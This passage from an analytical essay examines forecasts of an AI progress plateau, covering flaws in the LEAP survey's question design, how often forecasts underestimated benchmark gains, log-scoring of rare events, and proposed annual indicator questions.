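An expert's best forecast of the share of a panel that will choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the expert's own probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. If the survey scores squared errors, as LEAP did, the best answer is the average of the two shares weighted by their chances, which is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. If it scored absolute errors, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares.

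Few people would work this out while taking a survey, especially when the question and its scenarios filled more than three pages. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question. The institute's report also described it incorrectly in two ways, as the chance that each scenario would happen and as the chance that the panel would choose that scenario.

The institute defended asking about the panel's votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a question about progress itself impossible to score. It said this design also separates a forecaster's own stubborn opinion from what they expect their peers to conclude. It added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, so the criticism had no large effect on the results. The critics accepted that the problem concerned only one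 of 18 questions and didn't invalidate the rest, but that question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole.

By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to describe the figures as expected shares of the panel. That was the right correction, but it doesn't recover the missing probabilities. If the experts gave their true expected share *s*, the probability *p* of a scenario depends on *a*, the share who would choose it if it happened, and *b*, the share who would choose it if it didn't:

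$$p = \frac{s - b}{a - b}$$

For the slow scenario, *s* is 28%. If *a* is 90% and *b* is 20%, *p* is 11%. If *a* is 60% and *b* is 10%, *p* is 36%. These values of *a* and *b* are invented, because LEAP didn't ask for them. One critic suggested asking experts for their own probabilities as well as a prediction about the panel, which would have avoided the problem.

Another criticism, which matters even more for plateau forecasts, is that the survey had no option for less progress than LEAP's slow scenario. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. A co-author of the report replied that "best matching" includes slower worlds too, but that the question wasn't designed for extreme outcomes and they wouldn't use it to inform their views on such outcomes. A plateau is an extreme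 outcome, so the 28% shouldn't be used as a plateau forecast, even after conversion to a probability.

The same critic pointed to an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of rare events for comparison, it was 1 in 15 million. The author replied that this shows how hard it is to measure very small probabilities, which is a separate issue from question wording. The result is still a reason to be cautious about two plateau forecasts of exactly 5%, because people may choose that figure simply to mean "unlikely".

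### What the panel forecast in 2026

In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, they give a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20%, so the typical expert thinks AGI probably won't exist by 2040.

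Such a forecast doesn't imply a plateau, because AI could improve steadily until 2040 and still not meet the panel's demanding definition of AGI. Under that definition, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

The survey also asked what could block AGI by 2040, but the institute's summary doesn't include the answers. The next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered one possible obstacle. Its median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The US export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 came close to meeting this definition but didn't, because the models were already public. The 50% is not the probability of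 a plateau, since a restriction on one release could leave training unaffected.

### The record so far

Hardly any plateau questions have resolved. *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"* (Anthony, 2018) asked Metaculus forecasters to predict the index for the end of 2021. The 79 participants collectively predicted −0.632, and the result was −0.5. Whether that was a good forecast depends on how uncertain they were. No AI winter began in those years, so we can't tell from this question whether they would have predicted one.

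In *Will AI capabilities plateau with the next generation*, Metaculus later asked whether capabilities would plateau with each developer's next model. Forecasters gave a plateau a 9% chance with GPT-5, 18% with Google's Gemini 2 Ultra and 20% with Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. GPT-5 set a record on METR's time-horizon measure, so the 9% looks reasonable. But one outcome is only weak evidence that 9% was a better forecast than 20%.

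There is far more evidence on forecasts of the speed of AI progress, most of which were too low. In late 2025, LEAP asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and that earlier models had together already solved three.

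Forecasts of METR's time horizon became outdated just as quickly. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the best 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own:

- In 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
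- In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven with a million-dollar reward), in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take years.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They passed $100 billion by July.

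Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

### What errors about speed reveal

A forecaster can badly underestimate the speed of AI progress and still be right about the chance of a plateau. Someone who expected the time horizon to double every seven months, with a 5% chance of a plateau within five years, underestimated the speed. But 18 months without a plateau is little evidence for or against the 5% estimate. If plateaus begin at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in 18 months is 98% when the five-year risk is 5%, and 94% when it is 20%.

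The errors do count against forecasts that a plateau would begin in 2025 or early 2026, such as the sigmoid fitted to METR's data. They also suggest that some forecasters gave too much weight to a milder slowdown. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. If the doubling time had returned from four months to seven, growth would have fallen to 57% of its recent rate, barely above a threshold of half.

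Even so, a forecaster who gives a slowdown a 30% chance should expect no slowdown 70% of the time. The many errors in benchmark forecasts aren't independent evidence that 30% was too high, because the same advances in AI raised most of the scores. Forecasters who now confidently extend the faster trend could instead underestimate the chance of a slowdown.

### Scoring a rare event

Counting correct answers is a poor way to judge plateau forecasts, because someone who always predicts "no plateau" will nearly always be right. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* makes the general point that a hit rate depends on how hard the questions are, so forecasters can only be judged relative to one another.

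The logarithmic score is a standard way to make that comparison. A forecaster who gives an event probability *p* scores ln(*p*) if it happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Scores are never above zero, and higher is better. If the forecaster believes the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

$$q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

This is highest when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster's best strategy is to report their true belief. The table compares a forecaster who always gives a plateau a 5% probability with one who always gives it 20%.

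| Outcome | Score for 5% | Score for 20% | Lead gained by the 5% forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plateau | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.17 |
| Plateau | −3.00 | −1.61 | −1.39 |

A lead in total score also measures the weight of evidence. If the 5% forecaster leads by *D*, the outcomes are e^*D* times as likely under the 5% forecast as under the 20% forecast. Odds of 20 to 1 therefore require a lead of ln(20), or about 3.0.

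If the 5% forecast is right, the average gain per question is 0.95 × 0.172 − 0.05 × 1.386, or 0.094. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 then takes about 32 independent questions, or 160 years if each question covers a five-year window and the windows don't overlap.

Even 32 questions often wouldn't be enough for the evidence to reach 20 to 1. Each plateau cancels the gain from about eight questions without one, so the evidence reaches that level only if at most one of the 32 questions has a plateau. If the true probability of a plateau on each question is 5%, the chance of that is 52%.

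Splitting each five-year window into single years hardly shortens the wait, which is still about 156 years. A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year, and a 20% chance is about 4.4%. These annual chances are so close that each year provides only about a fifth as much evidence as a five-year window. Faster scoring requires more independent cases, but AI as a whole has only one history.

### Shorter questions

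A practical alternative is to score forecasters on events that might come before or accompany a plateau. In April, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave an 87% chance that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would rise by at least 30% in 2026. It gave 89% to a METR time horizon above 20 hours, which Manifold traders had raised to 96% by June. Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* used dated predictions to test the claim that AI would hit no "wall", including an 85% chance that AI would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by the end of August 2026.

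Forecasting questions need to be worded as carefully as plateau definitions. In May 2025, a market listed on Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* gave a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause "capabilities R&D" before 2027. OpenAI halted some of its training in 2026, but traders could argue about whether a two-week safety pause counts. The 2026 list's question on a one-month pause is clearer. It requires an agreement between leading companies, so halts by a single company don't count.

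For plateau forecasts, a useful set would repeat the same questions every year:

| Question | A yes would be evidence that | It wouldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Will the best ECI score rise by less than 7 points? | capability is growing at under half its recent rate | whether growth recovers the next year |
| Will capital spending by the four largest technology companies fall? | investment is shrinking | whether capability slows as a result |
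| Will the share of US firms using AI rise by less than 3 points? | deployment is slowing | whether the cause is weak demand, slow adaptation or restricted supply |
| Will any leading developer halt training for at least 30 days? | halts are getting longer | whether its rivals keep advancing |

Questions that resolve after 12 months would show within a year or two which forecasters notice changes early. They can't test a forecast of how long a plateau lasts, since a two-year plateau and a six-year one look the same after 12 months. Four questions a year also don't provide four independent results, because a single crash could decide several of them at once.

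Questions based on share prices also resolve quickly, but they measure AI capability less directly. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?*, which stood at 25% in March 2026, could resolve yes if the shares of seven large technology companies fell by at least 20% over three months.

Using short-term questions to choose whom to trust also assumes that skill carries over to other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions like the one about LiveCodeBench Pro and see what they believe about other topics. This is sensible for closely related topics, but it is currently biased for plateaus, because years of rapid progress favour people who always expect rapid progress, including any who would miss the start of a plateau.
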